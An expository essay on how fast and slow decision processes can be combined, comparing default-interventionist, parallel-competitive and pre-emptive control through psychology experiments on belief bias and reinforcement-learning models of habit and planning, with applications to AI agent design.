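# Default-interventionist and parallel-competitive control in AI agents with fast and slow decision processes

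## Two ways to combine a fast and a slow decision process

Dual-process theories in psychology hold that people think in two ways, one quick and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. Psychologists who accept this disagree about how the two interact. On the default-interventionist account, intuition answers first and deliberation may then correct it. On the parallel-competitive account, both run at once and their answers compete. Engineers who build an AI agent from a fast component and a slow one also have to decide how the two should interact, and these accounts give them two candidate designs.

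A chess-playing agent might have two parts. The first is a policy, a learned function from what the agent observes to what it does next, which picks a move in 30 milliseconds. The second is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which needs 10 seconds. In one position, the policy picks queen takes knight. The reasoning model would work out that the queen would then be trapped, and would choose a rook move instead. Which move the agent plays depends on how its designer has combined the two parts. The psychologist Jonathan Evans distinguished three ways to do this in *On the resolution of conflict in dual process theories of reasoning* (2007). He was describing human reasoning, but all three also apply to the chess agent.

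In **pre-emptive choice**, a rule selects one process based on the position, before either has produced an answer. The rule might send every position with a queen under attack to the reasoning model and everything else to the policy. If the rule selects the policy, the queen takes the knight after 30 milliseconds and nothing checks the move. If it selects the reasoning model, the rook moves after 10 seconds and the policy never runs.

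In the **parallel-competitive** arrangement, both processes start as soon as the position appears. The agent has one candidate move after 30 milliseconds and a second, different one after 10 seconds. An arbiter, a rule that picks or blends answers when both processes have produced one, then determines the move. The agent spends 10 seconds reasoning on every move, including the many on which the two processes agree.

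In the **default-interventionist** arrangement, the policy answers first, and a rule called the gate then determines whether to call the slow process. If the gate doesn't call the reasoning model, the policy's answer stands and the queen takes the knight at once. If it does, the rook move arrives after 10.03 seconds and replaces the queen move. This replacement is called an override. The deferral rate is the share of decisions that the gate passes to the reasoning model. At a deferral rate of 20 per cent, the agent reasons for 80 seconds over a 40-move game, compared with 400 seconds in the parallel arrangement.

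### What makes a process fast or slow

Psychologists have had trouble defining the two kinds of thinking. *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008) lists fourteen pairs of labels from the literature, such as automatic and controlled, associative and rule-based, and impulsive and reflective. Almost all the theories behind these labels distinguish rapid, automatic, high-capacity processes from slow, deliberative ones, but the other attributes they list for each kind do not form a very coherent set.

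*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) narrows the definitions of the two types of process. Type 2 processes, the slow kind, need working memory and make hypothetical thinking possible, in which a person supposes something while keeping it separate from what they believe to be true. Type 1 processes need no working memory and run automatically once triggered. They are typically faster, but speed is not part of the definition. The paper's list of common fallacies includes the beliefs that fast thinking must be Type 1 and that Type 1 processes cause all errors while Type 2 processes get things right. The second belief is also a mistake for AI agents, since a reasoning model can lead an agent to reject a good move.

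The distinction is easier to draw in an engineered agent, because its designers built the two parts. A fast process answers from learned associations, while a slow one reasons, searches or plans over many steps before it answers.

Evans and Stanovich hold the default-interventionist view of human thinking, in which fast Type 1 processing generates a default response and Type 2 reflection may intervene on it. Steven Sloman has argued since 1996 for a parallel view, in which an associative system and a rule-based system both work to produce a response and any conflict between them must then be resolved.

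### What each model predicts about time and conflict

Much of the argument has concerned belief bias, the tendency to accept a conclusion because it is believable, whether or not it follows from the premises. Psychologists call a problem a conflict problem when belief and logic support different answers, as when an unbelievable conclusion such as "some cats are not animals" follows from its premises. Stupple and Ball (2008), in *Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning*, worked out how long people should spend on the premises under each kind of theory.

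Under the pre-emptive theory that Stupple and Ball considered, people accept believable conclusions and reason only about unbelievable ones, so unbelievable conclusions should take longer whether or not belief conflicts with logic. The default-interventionist theory doesn't predict this difference, because it treats deliberation as equally likely to follow either kind of conclusion. The parallel theory predicts longer times on conflict problems, because the reasoner notices two different answers and needs extra time to resolve the conflict. Stupple and Ball also describe theories in which people try to reason first and rely on belief only when reasoning fails. An agent with a deadline could work this way, though this approach is not one of Evans's three.

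The two designs also predict different patterns of interference between logic and belief. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016) point out in *When fast logic meets slow belief* that if belief is the fast default and logic comes later, logic should have little chance to interfere when someone only has to judge whether a conclusion is believable. In a parallel system, interference can go in either direction, and the judgement that is simpler to compute should interfere with the other.

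These predictions are not clear-cut, because each depends on an assumption about the gate. If a default-interventionist reasoner has a gate that fires more often on conflict problems, those problems will take longer, just as in the parallel theory. *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models* (Gronchi and Perini, 2024) describes a similar proposal from psychology, a hybrid model in which slow thinking has two layers: a shallow monitor that is always on, and a deeper process that starts only if the monitor detects a conflict.

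Response times also combine the durations of several steps. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* splits the time for a conflict problem into D, the time needed to detect and resolve the conflict, and the time taken by whichever process produced the answer. The total is D + T(fast) or D + T(slow). An experimenter can observe the total and the answer, but not which process produced the answer.

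### Why the answers alone cannot decide

Answer frequencies are even weaker evidence. In his 2007 paper, Evans showed that a single additive probability model of people's responses is compatible with all three arrangements. Stupple and Ball describe his formula as a mechanism that favours logic with a certain probability. This compatibility is easy to check by hand with a closely related model, process dissociation.

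Ferreira, Mata and colleagues (2016), in *Analytic and heuristic processes in the detection and resolution of conflict*, used it on a choice between two trays of jelly beans, where drawing a red bean wins money. The small tray has 1 red bean in 10. The large tray has, say, 9 in 100. The small tray is the better bet, but the nine red beans are tempting. On other trials the large tray holds 11 in 100, so that temptation and arithmetic agree. Let C be the probability that the slow process controls the answer, and H the probability that, when it does not, the fast process produces a choice of the large tray. Then:

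- when the two agree, the probability of choosing the large tray is C + H(1 − C);
- when they conflict, it is H(1 − C).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C, and substituting C into either line gives H. Ferreira and colleagues asked one group of students to pick the tray that most people would pick. They chose the worse tray on 27.5 per cent of conflict trials and 10.9 per cent of the others. They therefore chose the large tray 89.1 per cent of the time when it was the better one, so C is 0.891 − 0.275, or about 0.62, and H is about 0.72.

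The arithmetic gives 27.5 per cent whether C is the share of trials that a pre-emptive rule sends to the slow process, how often an arbiter favours the slow answer, or how often a gate fires. If the three versions of the chess agent had the same C, they would play the same moves with the same frequency and differ only in how long they took.

| Arrangement | What C = 0.62 means | Time per move |
|---|---|---|
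| Pre-emptive choice | The rule sends 62% of positions to the reasoning model | 30 ms or 10 s; average 6.21 s |
| Parallel-competitive | The arbiter favours the reasoning model's move 62% of the time | 10 s every time, plus arbitration |
| Default-interventionist | The gate calls the reasoning model on 62% of moves | 30 ms or 10.03 s; average 6.23 s |

Even timing barely distinguishes the first row from the last. In practice, they differ because the default-interventionist agent already has a usable move while it deliberates. The model also has two unknowns to fit to two observed frequencies, so it can match almost any data, and a good fit is weak evidence for any mechanism. Miles et al. (2023), in *Testing Models of Cognition and Action*, had a similar problem with other models, which fitted their data equally well.

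An engineer has a large advantage over a psychologist here because the program can log which process ran and when. But without other evidence, equal scores do not show that two agents work in the same way, and a higher score does not show that the arrangement of the processes caused the improvement.

### Whether one process shapes the other's answer

Evans's three models differ in timing but do not specify whether either process affects the *content* of what the other produces. Psychologists call an architecture interactionist if one does and independent otherwise. Plain override counts as independent because the slow answer replaces the fast one without drawing on it.

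The chess agent's designer might save effort by letting the reasoning model consider only the five moves that the policy rates highest. If the rook move is not among them, the reasoning model will not find it, however long it reasons. Evans described the same failure in people in his 1989 heuristic-analytic theory, which his 2008 review summarises. In this theory, fast processing selects what seems relevant in a problem and deliberation works only on that selection, so the reasoner goes wrong whenever the selection omits something logically relevant.

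The slow process can also influence the fast one. The reasoning model might set a plan, such as a kingside attack, which the policy then follows for the next twenty moves. The policy chooses each move, so in a sense it makes the final decision, but the reasoning model has set the goal of those moves.

Interaction between the two processes also undermines the jelly bean calculation. Multiplying H by (1 − C) assumes that the processes operate independently, so that the nine red beans are equally tempting whether deliberation succeeds or fails. When one process feeds into the other, there is no particular reason to assume this, and the estimates of C and H no longer measure what they appear to measure.

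Between them, timing and content give three questions to ask of any agent that has a fast and a slow process:

1. When does the slow process start?
2. Does either process feed the other?
3. Which has the last word?

The psychological labels don't settle all three questions. "Default-interventionist" specifies when the slow process starts (after the fast answer, if the gate calls it) and mostly specifies which process has the last word, but it leaves the question about feeding open. Gronchi and Perini have matched some of the human models to AI designs that combine neural networks with symbolic rules. They pair serial theories with pipelines, and parallel theories with systems whose two halves run independently until an algebraic operator combines their outputs. They found no AI counterpart for the hybrid model. They also caution that psychologists build these models to predict human behaviour,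 including mistakes that an engineer has no reason to copy, so an accurate model of people could still be a poor design.

### Confidence, calibration and sensitivity

A gate has to evaluate the fast answer before there is a slow answer to compare it with. How people do this is an open problem. Wim De Neys, in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, argues that the popular accounts of how people switch from intuition to deliberation fail because they assume exclusivity, roughly the idea that some answers are available only through deliberation. If only deliberation could produce the rook move, it is hard to see how the intuitive process could detect that the queen move is wrong.

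AI designers commonly rely on confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that an answer is right. Two important properties of this number are easy to confuse. **Calibration** is how closely confidence matches the actual frequency of right answers. If confidence is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. **Sensitivity** is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

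Suppose a policy makes five moves, assigns each a confidence of 0.8, and gets four right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated on those five moves, but it has no sensitivity, because the wrong move has the same confidence as the right ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. A threshold gate can therefore only defer all five moves or none of them.

A second policy might make the same five moves, with a confidence of 0.6 on the four right ones and 0.5 on the mistake. It is badly calibrated, since its average confidence is 0.58 and it is right 80 per cent of the time. But its AUROC is 1, and a gate set at 0.55 sends only the mistake to the reasoning model.

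Calibration is still useful. If the figure of 0.8 is reliable, the designer knows that calling the reasoning model has at most a one-in-five chance of correcting a mistake, and can weigh that chance against the 10-second wait. But calibration alone does not identify which moves are most likely to be wrong. If the agent can defer only one move in five, a designer using the first policy can do no better than pick that move at random, which will catch a given mistake one time in five.

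## Experiments on people that set the two models against each other

Experiments on belief bias can test whether belief comes first. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, introduce the bias with a short argument: all flowers need water; roses need water; therefore, roses are flowers. Many people accept this argument. Its conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. The same reasoning would prove that humans are flowers, since humans also need water.

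On the default-interventionist account, the "yes" comes from the fast process, and the slow process often fails to check it. Belief should therefore interfere with judgments of logic, but logic should not interfere with judgments of belief, because people can make those before any logical analysis begins.

### Logic can disturb judgments of belief

Trippas and colleagues tested this prediction on 45 students. Each judged 64 arguments, half in the simple form modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q) and half in the harder form modus tollens (if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P). One modus ponens argument concluded that a child cries, from the premises that a happy child cries and that the child is happy. This conclusion follows from the premises but is hard to believe. Each conclusion appeared with two answer labels, either "valid" and "invalid" or "believable" and "unbelievable", so the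 students didn't know until then which judgment to make. Belief and logic supported different answers on half of the arguments.

A second experiment, with 84 students, used simple and complex syllogisms containing invented words such as "dralys". The table gives the share of correct judgments in both experiments.

| Argument | Judgment | No conflict | Conflict | Cost of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
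| Modus ponens | Belief | 93% | 63% | 30 points |
| Modus ponens | Logic | 97% | 73% | 24 points |
| Modus tollens | Belief | 91% | 67% | 24 points |
| Modus tollens | Logic | 86% | 69% | 17 points |
| Simple syllogism | Belief | 87% | 73% | 14 points |
| Simple syllogism | Logic | 90% | 72% | 18 points |
| Complex syllogism | Belief | 85% | 76% | 9 points |
| Complex syllogism | Logic | 71% | 50% | 21 points |

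When logic and belief conflicted on modus ponens problems, the accuracy of belief judgments fell by 30 points, whereas the default-interventionist account predicts little or no drop. The accuracy of logic judgments fell by 24 points, and the difference between the two drops was statistically significant. Trippas and colleagues concluded that modus ponens is so easy that people finish it before they have judged whether the conclusion is believable. For modus tollens, they found no significant difference between the drops, which they took as a sign that the two judgments were about equally hard.

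This comparison of how much conflict reduced accuracy is weaker than it looks. The raw gap was slightly larger for modus tollens (7 points) than for modus ponens (6 points), and the change in pattern between the two forms fell just short of significance in a direct test (p = 0.06). Accuracy on the easy arguments was also close to its ceiling, which compresses differences in percentage points. Conflict on modus ponens cut the odds of a right answer about twelvefold for logic judgments and eightfold for belief judgments, so the asymmetry is reversed when measured in odds. But conflict made belief judgments much less accurate on either measure, which the default-interventionist account has trouble explaining.

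The complex syllogisms produced a clearer asymmetry in the opposite direction. Conflict between belief and logic lowered accuracy by 21 points on logic judgments and 9 points on belief judgments. Under conflict, the students' logic judgments were right half the time, no better than chance, and took 11.8 seconds on average, compared with 8.3 for belief judgments.

Looking only at conflict problems avoids most of the ceiling effects. On these problems, students were 10 points more accurate on logic than on belief for modus ponens, about equally accurate for modus tollens and simple syllogisms, and 26 points less accurate on logic for complex syllogisms. Which judgment was easier depended on the argument, as the parallel account predicts. Trippas and colleagues concede that the complex syllogisms also fit the default-interventionist account, since belief judgments were faster there and belief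 interfered with logic more than logic interfered with belief. They mention one interpretation that fits all the data, in which the fast process can handle some logical arguments alone while others need the slow process.

The interference could also come from having two answers ready, because the students didn't know which judgment was coming and may have prepared both. Trippas and colleagues reply that having two answers ready would by itself produce the same interference at every level of difficulty.

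In *The logic-bias effect*, Howarth, Handley and Walsh (2015) had people judge arguments while saying a random number aloud every second, which occupies working memory. If belief judgments come from a fast process that needs no working memory, the extra task should not affect them. In the first experiment, on modus ponens, the task lowered accuracy from 89 to 84 per cent and slowed answers from 5.9 to 8.3 seconds, with no significant difference between belief and logic judgments. In the second, accuracy was 90 per cent for both kinds of judgment when belief and logic did not conflict, so a ceiling effect could not favour either. Conflict lowered accuracy to 72 per cent for belief judgments and 84 per cent for logic judgments.

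In the third experiment, people made the two kinds of judgment in separate blocks, so they had no reason to prepare both. Conflict between logic and belief still disrupted belief judgments more than logic judgments. But the number task now impaired logic judgments most, which is closer to what the default-interventionist model predicts.

Whether the interference comes from logic is less certain. Kosourikhina and Handley review evidence that people also find it harder to judge whether a conclusion is believable when the argument only looks valid. "If P then Q; Q; therefore P" is invalid, like the argument about roses, but its conclusion repeats part of its premises, and people tend to accept arguments that match in this way. On this view, matching and belief both favour "roses are flowers", so a problem that experimenters class as a conflict may involve none for the person solving it. The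 conflict would instead arise with "humans are flowers", where matching favours "yes" and belief favours "no".

This changes little in the dispute about timing, because the belief-based answer still competes with another fast answer. It matters more for how far to trust that other answer, since a shortcut that agrees with logic on the arguments in an experiment may fail on other arguments.

### The first answer is often the final one

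Interference shows that two influences overlap in time, but not which answer a person would give first. To find out, Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, used a two-response method in which people immediately give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like over a final answer. The default-interventionist account predicts that people who get a conflict problem right in the end usually got it wrong at first and then corrected themselves.

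Some of the problems were syllogisms. Others concerned base rates. For example, a group contains 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and someone drawn from it is strong. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but engineers outnumber boxers by 199 to 1, so the person is more likely to be an engineer.

Bago and De Neys ran four experiments, each with a different way of keeping deliberation out of the first answer. The first relied on instructions, the second set a deadline, the third gave people a pattern of dots to memorise, and the fourth combined the deadline with the dots. To choose the deadline, they asked a separate group just to read the problems and click on any answer. This took a little under three seconds on average, so they set the deadline at three seconds. The answers to conflict problems, averaged over the four experiments, were as follows.

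| First answer | Final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

When people's final answer was right, their first answer had also been right in 74.8 per cent of cases on base-rate problems and 87.6 per cent on syllogisms. Neither the deadline nor the dots reduced the share of problems that people got right both times. Guessing is a poor explanation, because guesses would be right equally often on every kind of problem. People were right both times on 91 per cent of base-rate problems without a conflict, compared with 30 per cent of those with one.

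Accuracy rose only a little in the second stage, from about 33 to 40 per cent on base-rate problems and from 46 to 48 per cent on syllogisms. People corrected about 15 per cent of their wrong first answers on base-rate problems and 11 per cent on syllogisms, and abandoned 10 and 8 per cent of their right ones, respectively. Most often, they gave wrong answers at both stages, which fits the default-interventionist view that people often fail to engage the slow process. They had been less confident in the first answers that they later changed, and they spent longer rethinking them. Confidence therefore gave some indication, before the rethinking began, of which answers to revisit.

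De Neys grants in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* that a critic can always say three seconds left room for a little deliberation, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how many seconds divide intuition from deliberation. He also cites a large study in which limiting deliberation lowered accuracy on classic bias problems from 62 to 52 per cent. Deliberation therefore helps, but people often reach the right answer without it.

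In *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, Dewey distinguishes producing an answer from choosing it. The fast process might produce both "boxer" and "engineer", but people mostly need deliberation to choose "engineer". Dewey accepts that the two-response results are evidence against a strict division of answers between the processes, but would keep a weaker division in which some answers are more likely, though not certain, to be selected through deliberation.

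### What could tell a person to start deliberating

If people often reach the right answer quickly, the slow process is worth using only some of the time. De Neys argues that neither of the two traditional models can explain how people know when to use it.

In the usual default-interventionist account, the slow process monitors the fast answer and steps in when the two conflict. But a conflict can't exist until the slow process has run and produced its own answer. In the task with two trays of jelly beans, the fast answer is the large tray, which has nine red beans. A gate that calls the slow process when this answer conflicts with the slow calculation (9 in 100 against 1 in 10) can't detect the conflict until the calculation is finished, and by then there is no reason to call the slow process. Adding a third system to compare the two answers doesn't help, because it also needs both answers.

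Some theorists suggest that a shallow, low-effort form of deliberation constantly monitors fast answers. De Neys replies that if shallow deliberation can work out that the small tray is better, effortful deliberation is unnecessary, and if it can't, it has nothing to compare with the fast answer.

The parallel model runs both processes every time, which avoids the question of when to start the slow one. De Neys objects that this wastes effort whenever the two agree, which is often. The person must also either wait for the slow answer, which removes the advantage of having a fast one, or act on a fast answer that hasn't been checked.

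Trippas and colleagues had already answered Evans's 2007 objection that running both processes at once is wasteful. They suggest that people start evaluating an argument's believability and its structure at the same time, and that both evaluations are mostly fast on easy problems. Running both then takes little effort and may even help, because people tend to perform better when two signals point to the same answer.

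De Neys's own solution also places the competition inside the fast process. Schooling has made ratios familiar to most adults, so the trays prompt two intuitions, "large" from the number of red beans and "small" from the proportion. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, written I₁ and I₂, which depends on how well practised it is. A fast, effortless monitor computes the uncertainty:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

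Deliberation starts when the uncertainty, U, rises above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. A person whose intuitions have strengths of 0.9 for "large" and 0.3 for "small" has an uncertainty of 0.4 and picks the large tray without further thought. If the strengths are 0.7 and 0.6, the uncertainty is 0.9 and deliberation begins. Deliberation can change these strengths. If it lowers the strength of "large" from 0.7 to 0.3, uncertainty falls to 0.7, deliberation stops, and "small" is now the stronger intuition.

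This makes the model a hybrid, in which several fast intuitions compete in parallel but the slow process runs only when the monitor triggers it. De Neys offers the formula as one possible form, and it behaves oddly in some cases. Two intuitions with strengths of 0.9 produce the same uncertainty as two with strengths of 0.1. More seriously, the person with strengths of 0.9 and 0.3 is confidently wrong and never deliberates, because a strong mistaken intuition triggers deliberation only if a rival is nearly as strong.

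The formula also weakens one part of De Neys's argument, his claim that a working gate requires the fast process to be able to produce the supposedly slow answer. When only one intuition comes to mind, U is 1 minus its strength, so a weak intuition can trigger deliberation without a rival. The circularity is a problem for a gate that needs to know the slow answer, but a confidence gate avoids it by estimating how likely the fast answer is to be wrong.

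Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, argue that De Neys neglected existing research on metacognition, people's monitoring of their own thinking. In their view, Ackerman and Thompson's 2017 meta-reasoning framework already addresses when deliberation starts and stops. One signal studied in this research is the feeling of rightness, the immediate sense of how right an answer is. People tend to reconsider an answer when this feeling is weak and keep it when the feeling is strong. Bago and De Neys's finding that people had low confidence in the initial answers they later changed fits this pattern well.

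But such feelings can mislead. In the first experiment by Trippas and colleagues, students were more confident in their belief judgments than in their logic ones, although they were, if anything, more accurate on logic.

### Deliberation may defend the first answer

The slow process may not search for a better answer when it is called. Evans made this point central to a revised default-interventionist model in 2019. In his original theory, people deliberated to rationalise choices they had already made by intuition. Later versions emphasised reasoning towards a new conclusion. The revised model includes both, but deliberation usually supports the first answer and intervenes less often.

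A person who has chosen the large tray might therefore deliberate for ten seconds and only look for reasons to support that choice. This may be one reason so few answers changed in the two-response experiments, as some people may have thought again only to defend their first answer. The experiments can't show how often this happened, because a person who defends an answer and keeps it looks much like one who never reconsidered. De Neys's model also allows for this kind of deliberation. Opening a gate to deliberation more often therefore won't necessarily produce more corrections, and the same concern applies to language models that write out reasons for an answer.

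Sherman and Klein (2023), in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic but does not accurately describe behavior*, argue that the default-interventionist framework, which De Neys keeps, constrains models needlessly, and that his adjustments to it raise doubts about parsimony and falsifiability. The hybrid model does look hard to falsify. It attributes a fast right answer to a strong correct intuition, a fast wrong answer to a strong incorrect one, and a slow answer of either kind to two intuitions of similar strength. Unless researchers measure these strengths separately from the answers they are meant to explain, the model can fit almost any result.

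### Whether there are two processes at all

A more radical possibility is that intuition and deliberation are the same process run under different settings. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested this with 128 people. Each made 60 choices between two stocks on the advice of four experts, and could see how often each expert had been right. Forst and Glöckner told one group to decide intuitively and quickly, and the other to take their time and reflect. The intuitive group took 5.6 seconds per choice and made the rational choice 87 per cent of the time. The reflective group took 9.2 seconds and did so 91 per cent of the time.

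Forst and Glöckner then asked what kind of process best explained each person's choices, response times and confidence. One candidate was a network in which the experts and the stocks are connected nodes. Activation spreads back and forth until the network settles on one stock, which takes longer the more the experts disagree. The other candidates were step-by-step rules, such as following the best expert who favours one stock over the other, or adding up all the advice, weighted by reliability.

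The network best fitted 59 per cent of people. If deliberation were a separate, rule-based process, the step-by-step rules should have fitted more people in the reflective group. Forst and Glöckner found no significant difference between the groups, and the network predicted response times and confidence better in the reflective group.

The network weighs all the advice in parallel within a single process, whereas in parallel-competitive control two processes race to give an answer. In the theory behind the network, a gate still controls deliberation, which starts when the network fails to settle into a coherent enough pattern. Deliberation then checks or adjusts the information the network uses.

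*Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing individuals. Among 249 participants, those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made more rational choices, but the same kind of network best explained the choices of both high and low scorers.

These experiments are a weak test of the cases that divide the two dual-process accounts. They showed all the relevant information on the screen and, unlike the trays, did not set a tempting wrong answer against a right one. A person could do well by weighing the evidence a little more carefully, without overriding anything. The network's predictions also correlated only modestly with individual response times, at 0.23 for the intuitive group and 0.29 for the reflective one. Forst and Glöckner warn against concluding that intuition and deliberation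 are identical in general, since other tasks may require a different process and they compared only a few models.

### What carries over to a designed agent

None of these experiments compared the same person using both arrangements, so they cannot show which performs better. The figures for correction are also poor guides to what an agent's slow process would achieve, because Bago and De Neys obtained them from online volunteers who earned 30 to 50 cents for solving problems designed to mislead them.

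The argument about circular gates carries over to AI agents, because it depends only on the order of operations. A gate that decides whether to run the slow process has to use information available before that process runs, such as confidence in the fast answer or disagreement between two fast answers.

Competing fast answers may be harder to produce in a machine than in a person. De Neys supposes that people acquire competing intuitions because practice turns slow answers into fast ones. The chess agent's policy would benefit from the reasoning model's past work only if its designers trained it on that work. It would still produce only one move unless they also had it propose alternatives.

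The argument that running both processes at once is wasteful applies only partly to AI agents. Human deliberation uses a limited working memory, so thinking about one problem leaves less capacity for others. An agent's slow process can run on separate hardware, where it uses energy and costs money but doesn't delay the fast process. Running both may then be worthwhile if the slow answer arrives in time and improves the action often enough.

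An engineer can also run the two-response experiment on an AI agent, without the deadline or the dot-memorization task used with people. The program records the fast answer to every problem, then runs the slow process on all of them, including those where the gate would have accepted the fast answer. The number of answers that change from wrong to right is the most that a perfect gate could gain over the fast process alone, and the number that change from right to wrong shows how many correct answers a poor gate could lose.

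## Habit and planning as competing controllers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Researchers distinguish two ways of estimating an action's value, which is the reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and acts well afterwards. One is fast and resembles habit, while the other is slow and resembles planning. Both produce numbers on the same scale, so a researcher can write an exact rule for choosing between them.

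### Cached and planned values

A **model-free** controller stores one number for each action in each situation and adjusts it based on later rewards. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call this caching. A **model-based** controller learns what each action leads to and computes an action's value when needed by searching a tree of possible consequences.

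Their example is a hungry rat in a box with a lever and a food tray:

- The rat presses the lever, and food drops into the tray.
  - If it then enters the tray, it eats (reward 1).
  - If it presses the lever again, it gets nothing (reward 0).
- The rat enters the tray first and gets nothing (reward 0).

The planner calculates values backward from the ends of the tree. Once the food has dropped, the better action earns 1, so pressing the lever is worth 1. Entering the empty tray is worth 0. After enough trials, the cache holds the same two values, but it does not record that the reward was food.

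Suppose an experimenter now pairs the food with illness, so that the rat no longer wants it. The planner changes the 1 at the end of the tree to 0, and the lever loses its value at once. The cached value stays at 1 until the rat presses the lever and experiences the result. Experimenters therefore deliver no food during the test, so that the rats can't learn anything new about it. Moderately trained rats press the lever much less, as a planner would, but extensively trained rats mostly keep pressing.

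Damage to one brain network leaves even heavily trained rats sensitive to the change in the food, while damage to another makes moderately trained rats insensitive to it. Each controller can evidently work without the other, so Daw and colleagues modelled them as separate and parallel.

### Letting the more certain controller decide

Daw and colleagues' model uses parallel-competitive control with an explicit arbiter. Both controllers evaluate every action and track how uncertain their estimates are. For each action, the arbiter uses only the estimate with the smaller variance. The agent then picks an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely.

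The rule can explain why rats shift from planning to habit. Early in training the planner's estimates are more certain, because a single discovery about the food immediately changes its values for all the actions that lead there, while the cache updates its values one action at a time, working back from the food. With practice the cache's estimates become more certain too, but the planner's estimates keep an error that grows with each step of look-ahead, because it can't search a large tree completely. The cache therefore ends up controlling the lever press, which is two steps from the food, but not the entry into the tray, which is one step away.

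Rats behave roughly this way, although Daw and colleagues call the evidence about the tray less persuasive. They also assume the look-ahead error in their model. Their simulations show that the rule can produce the rats' behaviour, but not that rats follow the rule.

Suppose the cached value of an action is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the planned value is 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The cache is more certain, so the arbiter uses 0.6. Daw and colleagues mention that an arbiter could instead average the two estimates according to their certainty. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives the cache a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and the planner 1/0.04 = 25:

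(100 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.4) / 125 = 0.56

If a second action is worth 0.58, the agent favours the first action under winner-take-all and the second under averaging.

Averaging the two controllers' estimates is better than winner-take-all if their errors are independent. But the controllers learn from the same experience, so their errors may well be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the most accurate weighted average in this example gives the planned value no weight, so winner-take-all is the right rule.

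Neither rule helps when a controller is wrong but has low uncertainty. After heavy training, the cached value of pressing the lever has a small variance because pressing it has produced food so many times, and making the food unpleasant doesn't change that variance. The arbiter then discards the planner's correct answer.

### Planning only when it is worth the wait

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) objects that the planner in this model runs on every decision. Animals decide faster with practice, which would not happen if they always planned. Rats learning a maze pause at junctions and turn their heads from one path to the other, and they do this less after long training.

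In Keramati and colleagues' own model, the habit system always supplies values, and a gate determines whether planning is worth the delay. It compares two quantities for each action:

- The benefit is the reward that the agent can expect to gain by learning the action's true value. This knowledge helps only if it changes the choice, either because the favoured action proves worse than the runner-up or because another action proves better than the favourite.
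- The cost is the average reward per second multiplied by the number of seconds that planning takes, since the agent could have spent that time earning rewards.

The planner runs only if the benefit exceeds the cost. Otherwise the habitual value stands.

Suppose the habit system values the favoured action at 0.6 and the runner-up at 0.5, planning takes one second, and the agent earns 0.02 per second on average. If the favoured action's value has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected gain from checking it by planning is about 0.008. This is less than the 0.02 the agent would forgo while planning, so it acts on habit. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the gain is about 0.040 and the agent plans. If the agent earned 0.05 per second, it would act on habit in both cases.

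This is close to default-interventionist control. The gate uses only the habit system's estimates, so it avoids the circularity that De Neys found in gates that need the slow system's answer. The gate can also call the planner for just one action, and the agent then compares that action's planned value with the cached values of the others. With practice, control passes from planning to habit, much as it does from slow solvers to fast ones in SOFAI, an AI architecture that checks a fast solver's answer before calling a slow one.

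The two models make different predictions about a rat choosing between two levers for two different foods. In Keramati and colleagues' model, planning continues if the foods are about equally valuable, because a small correction could reverse the choice. If one food is much better, habit should take over. Under the 2005 rule, planning should persist in both cases, because only the controllers' certainty matters. The available experiment used equally valued foods, and its results fit both models. Keramati and colleagues knew of no test with unequally valued foods.

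Their gate treats the planner as perfectly informed, so at the start of a new task it may use the planner even when the planner has no better information than the habit system. The gate also can't respond to information that only the planner has. In one simulation, an agent with 240 training trials kept pressing the lever after the food had become poisonous. It began planning again only after a run of unrewarded presses had lowered its average reward and narrowed the gap between the habitual values of its actions. The lower average reward meant that the agent lost less by taking time to plan. An agent with 40 training trials was still planning when the food changed, and it adjusted at once.

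### Habit and planning in human choices

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, looked for both kinds of value in 17 people using a task now called the two-step task. On each of 201 trials, a person chose between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A led to one screen (pink, say) 70 per cent of the time and to another (blue) 30 per cent. Choosing B reversed these probabilities. Each screen offered two more options, whose chances of paying out drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent.

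Suppose someone chooses A, lands unexpectedly on the blue screen and wins money. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again because A ended in a reward, whereas a planner becomes more likely to choose B because B is more likely to lead to the blue screen. The participants' choices reflected both tendencies. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so when that choice had led to an unexpected screen.

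Daw and colleagues fitted each person's choices with a weighted mixture:

value = w × planned value + (1 − w) × cached value

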